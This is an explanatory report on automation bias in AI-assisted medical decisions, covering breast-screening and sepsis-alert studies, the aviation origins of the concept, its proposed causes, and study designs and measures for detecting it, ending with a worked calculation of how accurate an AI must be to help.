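# Automation bias in AI-assisted medical decisions and proposals for an external body to oversee it

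## How AI advice enters a medical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Much of it now uses artificial intelligence (AI), programs that learn patterns from many past cases and apply them to new ones. Hospitals use these programs to look for tumours on scans, warn of dangerous infections and, more recently, answer questions in ordinary language. Usually the software advises and a doctor or nurse decides, so the value of the advice depends a good deal on how they use it. Automation bias is the error of following automated advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Some health-policy documents call for a body independent of both the hospital and the software company to oversee AI in care. Whether such a body could detect or reduce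 automation bias is a narrower question than whether medical AI needs regulation, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the advice reaches the person who decides.

### One patient, from image to outcome

A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled about 106,000 women and followed them long enough for researchers to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI helped to sort and read the images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It is easiest to follow through the example of one woman aged 54, close to the median age in the trial.

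After a radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast, a program called Transpara analyses the images and gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all examinations receiving each score. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists see the score in the worklist and again on the monitor, so they know it before they form a view. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious spots, but radiologists first read the images without the marks and then look again with them showing. Radiologists in the trial were instructed to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms. If in doubt, they could refer the case to a consensus meeting.

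The radiologist either clears the patient or recalls her for further tests. If she is recalled, more imaging and perhaps a biopsy will usually show whether she has cancer, but no such check follows if she is cleared. An overlooked tumour will then go undetected until she notices a lump or has her next screening. Doctors call a cancer found between screening rounds an interval cancer, and the MASAI team needed two years of follow-up to count these cases.

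When a cancer is diagnosed between screenings, after an all-clear, it may still be unclear whether the original decision was wrong, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 of these "interval cancers" in Switzerland and found visible signs in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. In a similar review of 46 interval cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged that 17% had plainly been missed and that the all-clear had been correct in 41%. The rest showed only minimal signs. A later diagnosis therefore does not prove that anyone misread the image, let alone that a low AI score influenced the reader.

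### Three forms of advice

This woman's radiologist received the AI's advice as marks and categories on images. The timing of such advice can vary even within one product. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study of 461,818 screened women, examined a viewer with two AI features. The first tags examinations as "normal" if the model rates them highly unsuspicious, which it did for 57% of the total, and the radiologist sees the tag in the worklist before opening the images. The second, which the makers call a safety net, stays hidden until the radiologist has read the images and judged them unsuspicious. If the model rates the same images highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it.

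Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, slightly less than half, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no label. The shorter time may reflect trust in the tag, but images without any suspicious feature are presumably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the control group for comparison.

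A risk score runs in the background and interrupts the clinician with an alert. Many are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, because early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, supplied by the American company Epic Systems for use with its electronic patient records, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Most patients trigger no alert at most hours, and a busy clinician may treat the lack of an alert as advice too. Many hospitals also let staff mute the alerts for some hours, so staff who mute a false alarm can miss a later true one.

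The current version of the model was in use at 731 hospitals in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it at four large US health systems and calculated the threshold each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at two of the systems but not at the other two.

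The newest form of AI advice is a written answer from a large language model (LLM), a type of AI system that is trained on text and powers tools such as ChatGPT. The clinician usually starts the exchange by typing a question or a description of the case, and the model replies in fluent prose, perhaps listing possible diagnoses with reasons for each. The clinician may do this before thinking the case through, or afterwards as a check. No threshold separates firm answers from shaky ones, though the wording may signal uncertainty.

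*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a randomised trial that used vignettes, written cases that stand in for real patients. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the physicians with access to it.

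An LLM can also write a draft for a clinician to approve. HIQA, the Irish authority that sets standards for health and social care, gives discharge summaries and referral letters as examples in its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No mark or score draws attention to an error in such a draft, so the clinician has to catch it by reading.

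### Counting right and wrong answers

All three forms of advice can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is an alarm about a disease that the patient does not have. A false negative is an all-clear for a patient who does have it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test picks out, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly leaves alone. The AI group in MASAI supplies real numbers:

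| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 (true positives) | 772 (false positives) | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 (false negatives) | 51,851 (true negatives) | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

The counts of recalls and detected cancers come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the 82 interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The table's other counts are calculated from these by subtraction. Sensitivity is 338 out of 420, or 80.5%, and specificity is 51,851 out of 52,623, or 98.5%. Both match the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Standard double reading had the same specificity but a sensitivity of 73.8%. The table counts every interval cancer as a false negative,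 which is a fairly harsh convention because many of these cancers show nothing on the screening mammogram, even in retrospect.

These figures describe radiologists working with AI. The software alone has no single sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on the threshold for calling an examination positive. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study of a commercial product, shows how much the threshold matters. When the researchers counted the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations as negative, those examinations included only 1.8% of the cancers that screening had detected. When they used a second score from the same product and counted only the top 3% as positive, they missed 18.5% of those cancers.

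The rarity of a condition also affects how many alerts are false. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the MASAI women had cancer, so even a specificity of 98.5% produced more than two false alarms for every cancer found. The ratio is worse for sepsis. At the threshold that Epic recommends for initial evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% across 31,951 hospital stays, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians see them, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who doubts an alert is therefore usually right, which makes the true alerts easy to dismiss. Following every alert would be no better, and clinicians who waited for an alert before suspecting sepsis would miss more than a third of cases.

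### Who can see an error

Five parties have a stake in an AI-assisted medical decision: the manufacturer, the healthcare organisation (a hospital, practice or health service), the clinician, the patient and the regulator. The manufacturer develops the product and places it on the market, and the healthcare organisation puts it to use. The EU's AI Act calls these two the provider and the deployer. HIQA points out that a hospital that builds its own software takes on the manufacturer's duties too. In Europe, an independent assessor called a notified body checks higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale, and a national regulator oversees the notified bodies and monitors the market afterwards.

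The manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator each have different information about an error. The manufacturer knows how the product performed in its own tests. Epic, for instance, had results from three validation sites. But the hospital holds the records of what a doctor did after a particular alert and what happened to the patient, and others don't see them unless the hospital shares them. The regulator can examine the evidence behind a device, but after that it depends largely on what others report.

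The healthcare organisation is better placed because it holds the alerts, the orders and much of the patient's later history, and could link them. But it often does not even check whether the product works on its own patients. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them locally.

Clinicians are the only people who see the AI's advice alongside the rest of the evidence, but they may never learn how a case ended. A radiologist who clears a woman may not learn that another clinic found a tumour eighteen months later. Clinicians who spot a problem may not know what to do about it. Mingels and Penders (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, and found that the clinicians had little legal or organisational support for responding to errors.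 The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output, while the experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen people in one country are a small sample, but the clinicians' complaint is plausible.

The patient lives with the result of the decision and generally knows the least about how it was made. For the woman in the Swedish trial, the examination felt like any other. If she later develops cancer, she will know that something may have been missed, but not what score the software gave her or whether the radiologist paid attention to it.

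Identifying automation bias also requires knowing what the clinician would have decided without the advice, which is the hardest information to get. The German safety net happens to capture it, because the radiologist has to commit to a judgement before the alert appears. The Swedish risk score does not, because the reader sees it from the start. An ordinary hospital record shows that an alert fired and that a doctor ordered antibiotics, but not whether the doctor used good judgement, obeyed the alert blindly, or had already decided to order them.

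### Advice and action

So far a person has always stood between the output and the patient. Some newer systems can prepare orders, write to patients or start a sequence of steps by themselves. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published a five-level scale for sorting them in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026:

| Level | Name |
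|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support |
| A1 | Advisory decision support |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A1 the software gives advice, which takes effect only if the clinician adopts it and carries it out. At A2 the software prepares the action itself, such as a prescription ready to send, but a person must give explicit and informed approval in each case before it goes ahead. This is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop", and legal safeguards tend to rely on it. From A3 upwards the software may act without anyone approving the individual case.

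The levels apply to a task and its action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The German "normal" tag is advice as long as a radiologist still reads the images. Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a programme in which no one reads the images tagged normal and the tag becomes the final result, which would be a delegated action under Liu and Liu's definitions. Cancer detection in the simulation was still about 17% higher than in the control group, but the programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found despite the tag. The Swedish trial arguably already included some delegation. Radiologists made every recall decision, but the software chose whether one or two of them read each case, and no one approved each choice.

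Liu and Liu present the scale as a proposal and leave it to independent evaluation to test whether different people would classify the same system alike. The scale is precise enough to identify where automation bias, in the sense relevant here, can occur. At A1 and A2, a clinician is supposed to judge each case but may let the software's output replace that judgement. Beyond A2, clinicians are not expected to judge each case, so the risk depends on the software's own errors and how closely people supervise it.

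## What automation bias is and what it is not

Psychologists identified this error and named it automation bias while studying how people fly aircraft with the help of computers, long before hospitals had much AI.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The aviation industry automated more and more of flying in the late twentieth century, largely because human error had caused so many accidents. Flight computers began to plan fuel-efficient routes, navigate and monitor for faults. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that these aids removed some errors and introduced others. Skitka described two kinds in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow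 an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

One experiment in the report measured both how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students did a simulated flying task on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average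 of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 out of 100, against 84), because the aid was usually right.

Separate research dealt with complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention.

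Medicine had examples of automation bias well before the current generation of AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of LLMs in infectious disease consultations, describes several. In one study, computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrical tracings of the heart. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs. In another, erroneous alerts in electronic prescribing software increased prescribing errors.

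The idea is harder to apply in a clinic than in a cockpit. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right, so if the aid conflicted with a gauge, the aid was wrong. A doctor who disagrees with the software usually has no such gauge and must weigh one fallible source against another.

### A definition for medicine

Clinicians can make both commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a clinician acts on incorrect automated advice, for instance by starting antibiotics after a false sepsis alert. In an omission error, a clinician misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a deteriorating patient whose score never crossed the threshold. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies the same distinction to mental health care.

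Either error counts as automation bias only if other available evidence should have changed the decision. Acting on the false sepsis alert is automation bias if the patient's notes already explained the fast pulse and fever, but not if everything on the chart looked like sepsis. The definition can be hard to apply because it requires judging what evidence was available and whether it should have changed the decision.

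Suppose a dermatologist follows a program's verdict that a mole is harmless. The mole looks ordinary and nothing in the patient's history is concerning, but it turns out to be a melanoma. The advice was wrong and may harm the patient, but this is not automation bias because no available evidence contradicted the advice. The error came from the program or from the limits of what anyone could see, so neither more careful checking nor training doctors to be more sceptical would have helped this patient.

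A case is harder to classify when the radiologist checks the advice and is still persuaded by it. Suppose the software marks a spot as suspicious, and the radiologist compares it with earlier images and agrees, although the spot has plainly harmless features. This counts as automation bias because the definition concerns the decision, not the effort behind it. If the features were ambiguous, radiologists working without the software would have disagreed about them too, and giving the software some weight was probably sensible.

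Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, suggest that checking can also go wrong because a proposed diagnosis may direct doctors' attention towards the features that fit it. Clinicians' accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a crossover trial in which the same clinicians worked with and without AI. Nearly half of the errors they made with AI were associated with its misleading effect, but in interviews they denied that it had misled them.

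Contrary evidence is best treated as available if a competent doctor could have checked it in the time the task properly requires, even if the doctor was given less time. Otherwise, a hospital could reduce its automation bias on paper by giving doctors less time. Suppose the evidence was in the patient's record, but the clinic allowed two minutes per patient. The rushed decision would still count as automation bias, though much of the blame may belong to whoever set the schedule. A decision made in a real emergency, when nobody could have looked further before acting, would not count.

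A radiologist may miss a tumour that the AI did not mark. The miss is an omission error due to automation bias only if the tumour was visible and the radiologist would have caught it without the software. Nobody can establish this from one case, because radiologists also overlook tumours without AI. Skitka could attribute the missed events to the aid because students without it missed almost none of them. Researchers in a clinic need a similar comparison, so the evidence for omission errors is usually a difference in miss rates with and without AI, which rarely identifies the patients affected.

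### Proposed causes

The oldest explanation is that people with an automated aid pay less attention to everything else. Skitka wanted to know whether they fail to look at the other evidence, or look at it and then discount it. In another experiment, 70 students imagined piloting a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, varied those reliability figures, and asked which engine they would shut down.

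The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Two similar experiments, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also found no general preference for the computer, although people tended to favour whichever source called for action. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulation had probably followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges. That is a fair inference, but the students choosing between sources had clear percentages to read, whereas doctors seldom know how reliable each of their sources is.

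Physicians can also neglect evidence in front of them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment, the treatment was moderately and equally effective in both groups of patients. In the other, it did not work at all. The physicians trusted the classification both times, and in the second experiment they did not notice that the treatment was useless. It is unclear whether they overlooked the results or explained them away.

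Trust built by earlier correct advice is another likely cause. After a hundred sound recommendations, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely errs, and so miss its few mistakes. But people can follow a machine too readily without overrating it. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's accuracy, at about 82% instead of 94%, yet still obeyed most of its wrong instructions.

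*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two philosophical accounts of the error, one treating it as a cognitive heuristic, or mental shortcut, and the other as excessive trust. The students' low opinion of the aid fits the shortcut account better. Trust may still have played some part, since students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds.

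Workload makes shortcuts more attractive. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as they do on most hospital wards. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users also defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. However, an aid does not necessarily free up attention for other work. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with the aid found the session just as difficult as students without it did, and they were no better at keeping the symbol on its target.

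The last proposed cause is a sense that the machine shares the responsibility. In the flight simulation, students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors and, especially, more commission errors. But they reported this feeling after the session, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

Liu and Wu tested the idea directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). They asked 96 licensed physicians to diagnose ten vignettes adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's, and could revise their own if the two differed. The statement of how doctors and the AI's developers divided responsibility varied between groups, as did the reminders of it during the task.

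Physicians who read that responsibility was shared equally got 49.6% of final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a control group. That gap could be due to chance (P = 0.07), but their confidence was clearly a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference (59.6%). Physicians did best (71.7%) under an arrangement that drew attention to responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

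These estimates are rough because each group had 24 physicians. Liu and Wu also measured accuracy across all cases, not how often physicians followed wrong advice. Their results make shared responsibility a plausible cause of automation bias but do not prove that it is one.

### Related ideas

Automation complacency means checking a system less closely because one assumes it works. It describes how someone monitors a system, whereas automation bias describes a decision that went wrong. A radiologist who barely glances at images tagged "normal" is complacent even if every image is normal, but commits automation bias only when they miss a visible tumour in one. Complacency is therefore a common cause of omission errors. Janhonen and colleagues argue that complacency is partly learned carelessness, so experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

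Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives, whether it comes from a computer, a referral letter or the patient's spouse. It can produce the same mistakes as automation bias, but the order of events can help distinguish the two. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), researchers report that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. One researcher called this a form of automation bias. That may be right, but anchoring would produce the same pattern with advice from any source.

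Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject correct automated advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a possible case in Copenhagen, where software analysed emergency calls as they happened and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. It was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer cases. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those working alone. They seem to have neglected the alerts, though nobody studied why. The software also raised relatively many false alarms, so some of this caution may have been justified.

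Aversion to algorithmic advice appears to be common. Epocrates, a medical reference service, says that 75% of studies on such advice found aversion and that it is strongest among people with high expertise. The 2,280 members of the public who took part in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* read identical medical advice and rated it as less reliable if they thought AI had been involved. Aversion matters for any attempt to fix automation bias, because doctors who learn to distrust all automated advice will follow wrong advice less often but reject correct advice more often. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

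Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after long use of an aid. One study of colonoscopy suggests that this may happen. A doctor can show automation bias on the first day with a new program, whereas deskilling takes time and becomes visible when the program is switched off. Deskilling may make automation bias more likely, since a doctor who has lost the skill of reading an image is less able to notice that the software has misread it. Van Zyl adds that trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

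The most important distinction is between automation bias and reasonable trust in a source that is usually right. Suppose a program is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a doctor working alone is right in 85, and nothing in the individual case indicates which to believe. The best policy is then to follow the program every time, even though this leads to five errors. The doctor shows automation bias only by continuing to follow the program when something about the patient gives good reason to think it is wrong.

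### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) question whether the evidence shows that the automation itself matters. They criticize a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which, according to NEJM Clinician, physicians did worse with flawed ChatGPT suggestions than with error-free ones. They object that lower scores after wrong LLM advice show the general effect of inaccurate information, whatever its source. A misprinted textbook would presumably lower scores too, but that would not be evidence of a bias specific to textbooks.

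If every participant receives advice from the same source and only its accuracy varies, a study cannot show how much the source itself affected the result. Adding a group without advice does not solve this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. This is good evidence that the advice did harm, but the same advice from a colleague might have done as much. In grading this literature, Sánchez treats trials that lack the comparison needed for their conclusion only as a source of hypotheses.

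The strength of the objection depends on how automation bias is defined. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes it as relying too much on automated systems compared with one's peers. Under that definition, researchers can't show automation bias without comparing how much doctors rely on AI with how much they rely on colleagues. This report uses a less demanding definition, under which a doctor who follows wrong AI advice against good evidence shows automation bias, even if the same doctor would have followed a colleague just as readily. But "automation" then describes where the advice came from, not why the doctor accepted it. If doctors defer equally to everyone, warning them about machines addresses only part of the problem.

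An experiment can separate automation bias from a general tendency to follow advice by giving doctors the same wrong advice, in the same words and at the same moment, and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. If the doctors who were told it came from an AI make more mistakes, then believing that advice is automated contributes to the errors.

Gaube and colleagues ran this experiment with 265 physicians in the US and Canada. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told participants either that it came from an AI system or that it came from an experienced radiologist.

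Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under both labels. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

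This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though not conclusively. The estimates are imprecise, so the odds of a correct diagnosis could still have differed between the labels by a factor of about two. Every physician received advice, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes they would have made without it. The advice was also brief and concerned X-rays, so doctors might respond differently to a page of confident LLM prose with a colleague's name on it.

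A label also captures only part of the difference between software and a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically consult each other after a first look at the case, when they can ask questions and hear how sure the other person is. Software may give its advice first, on every patient, with no sign of doubt. Even if doctors trust software no more than a colleague, they may receive far more unrequested advice from it, and when they are easiest to sway. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* adds that checking a suggestion is a different mental task from diagnosing unaided. An experiment that compares doctors with and without AI therefore changes the task as well as the information.

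The comparison with a colleague also doesn't test for omission errors, because Gaube's participants received explicit advice on every case. Skitka's flight simulation did show that people miss more events when a usually reliable aid fails to prompt them. Testing whether the automation is responsible would require replacing the aid with a human lookout who misses the same events.

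## Measuring automation bias, and when AI advice still helps

A hospital needs to know how often doctors accept wrong advice from AI software and, separately, whether the software's correct advice makes up for it. Suppose an AI gives doctors a yes-or-no answer about a disease for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them.

| | Patients | Doctors right without AI | Doctors right with AI |
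|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 730 (81%) | 855 (95%) |
| AI wrong | 100 | 70 (70%) | 35 (35%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 890 |

The software helps overall, because doctors make 90 more right decisions with it than without it. But among the 100 patients it is wrong about, doctors make 35 fewer right decisions than they would alone. To show both this loss and the larger gain, a study has to report the totals and also the results for the patients the AI was wrong about.

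### What each study design can show

The most direct design compares clinicians who have the AI with clinicians who don't. Researchers can randomly assign clinicians or patients to the two conditions, or ask the same clinicians to read the same cases with and without the AI, some weeks apart. Either way, they measure the net effect of the software, including omission errors. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a trial of this kind, cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women while the reading workload fell by 44%.

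Totals like these combine the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong. To detect automation bias, researchers have to compare each group separately with unaided work. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial that allows this. Twenty-two physicians in Japan read 16 written cases, and half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ten diagnoses suggested by an AI. The correct diagnosis was on the AI's list in eight of the 16 cases. An eye-tracking study reviewed by Sánchez made a similar comparison for omission errors. On cancers that the AI had missed, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

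Even when researchers split the cases, this design gives only a net figure. The 35 lost decisions in the example could mean that the AI misled doctors 35 times, or that it misled them 40 times and, in five other cases, a wrong suggestion prompted them to think again and find the right answer.

Researchers can see when advice changes someone's mind by asking for a judgement before the advice and another after it. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, did this with 26 British general practitioners (GPs), who each prescribed for 20 simulated patients. The advice was right 70% of the time. The GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, because they changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Switches from right to wrong are good evidence of automation bias as defined earlier, because the doctor already had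 enough information to decide correctly, unless the first answer was a lucky guess.

But asking doctors for a first judgement changes the task. Doctors who have committed to an answer may defend it more than they would in a clinic where the advice comes first. They have also already examined the case, so the design will detect few of the errors caused by relying on the software without looking properly.

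People also change their answers on a second look for reasons unrelated to the advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 pictures of eardrums, then diagnose them again with advice the researchers had made up. Even when the advice agreed with their right answers, participants changed 9% of them. A control group that took a second look without any advice would show how much of the switching is unrelated to the advice.

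A third design compares correct advice with deliberately wrong advice. Researchers plant the errors, so they know which advice is wrong and can randomly assign which doctors receive it. If doctors do worse with the wrong advice, the advice must be influencing them. But the comparison does not show how they would have done without advice.

Among the 1,000 patients, doctors with AI are right in 95% of cases when the AI is right and 35% when it is wrong, a gap of 60 percentage points. Harm from wrong advice accounts for only 35 of those points, and the benefit of right advice accounts for 14. The remaining 11 arise because the patients the AI gets wrong are harder to diagnose anyway. Planting errors at random removes the 11 points, but researchers still need a group of doctors working without AI to separate the harm from the benefit. Qazi and colleagues' trial of flawed ChatGPT suggestions had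 no such group.

### Turning decisions into measures

Researchers can record whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table below sorts the 1,000 patients into these patterns, using the simplest assumption, that doctors only change their minds towards the AI's answer. The formulas use the names in the last column.

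| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Patients | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 730 | |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 35 | Kept |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 35 | Lost |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 125 | Corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 45 | Uncorrected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | |

The main measures follow from these counts, with N standing for the total number of cases.

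| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice followed | final decisions matching wrong advice / all cases with wrong advice | 65/100 = 65% |
| Right judgements changed to wrong | lost / (lost + kept) | 35/70 = 50% |
| Wrong judgements changed to right | corrected / (corrected + uncorrected) | 125/170 = 74% |
| Technological impact | odds of a right decision with AI / odds without AI | (890/110) / (800/200) = 2.0 |
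| Automation bias ratio | [lost / (N − lost)] / [kept / (N − kept)] | 1.0 |
| Detrimental algorithmic aversion | [uncorrected / (N − uncorrected)] / [corrected / (N − corrected)] | 0.33 |

The share of wrong advice that doctors follow is the easiest to measure, since it doesn't require recording their judgement before they see the advice, but it overstates the software's influence. Of the 65 decisions that matched wrong advice, 30 would have been wrong anyway. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, show that researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. The traditional approach counts all 65 as over-reliance, while a newer one counts only the 35 in which the doctor was initially right.

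Agreement with an AI can overstate how much clinicians rely on it, even when its advice is mostly good. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study in which 12 radiologists assessed 120 knee scans before and after seeing the output of a simulated AI. Their final decisions matched the AI's in 71% of cases, but they had changed their minds to match it in only 3%, so most of the agreement did not come from following the advice.

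The choice of denominator also matters. Goddard's 5.2% is a share of all 520 prescribing decisions, or about 27 switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The advice was wrong in about 156 cases, and the GPs would initially have been right in roughly half of those, or about 78. If all 27 switches followed wrong advice, the GPs gave up about a third of those 78 right answers. The 5.2% is correct, but on its own it could make the problem seem minor.

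The last three measures in the table come from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), and Hedman and colleagues used them in the eardrum study. Technological impact is the odds of a right decision with the AI divided by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means doctors do better with the AI. It doesn't measure how many errors the AI introduced. Detrimental algorithmic aversion compares how often doctors keep a wrong answer after correct advice with how often they switch to the right one, so a low value is good.

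The automation bias ratio is easy to misread. N is usually much larger than the other counts, so the ratio is close to the number of right judgements lost divided by the number kept. A value of 1 therefore means that doctors abandoned about half of their right judgements after seeing wrong advice, as in the example. Campagner and colleagues treat values near or below 1 as no significant indication of automation bias. This threshold is too lenient for medicine, where losing even a tenth of right judgements could be serious. Hedman and colleagues found a ratio of 0.9 among their most experienced doctors and concluded that wrong suggestions had not misled them, yet these doctors' accuracy on the images with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%. The share of right judgements changed to wrong is a better measure for most purposes.

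### How accurate the AI has to be

The software in the example helps because it is right much more often than it is wrong. To find the point at which it stops helping, keep the four percentages in the first table fixed and let the AI's accuracy vary. Each time the AI is right, it raises the doctor's chance of a right decision from 81.1% to 95%, a gain of 0.139. Each time it is wrong, it lowers that chance from 70% to 35%, a loss of 0.35. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the average change per patient is

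0.139 × p − 0.35 × (1 − p)

This equals zero when p = 0.35 / (0.139 + 0.35), or about 0.72. The doctors would therefore be better off with the software only if its accuracy is above about 72%.

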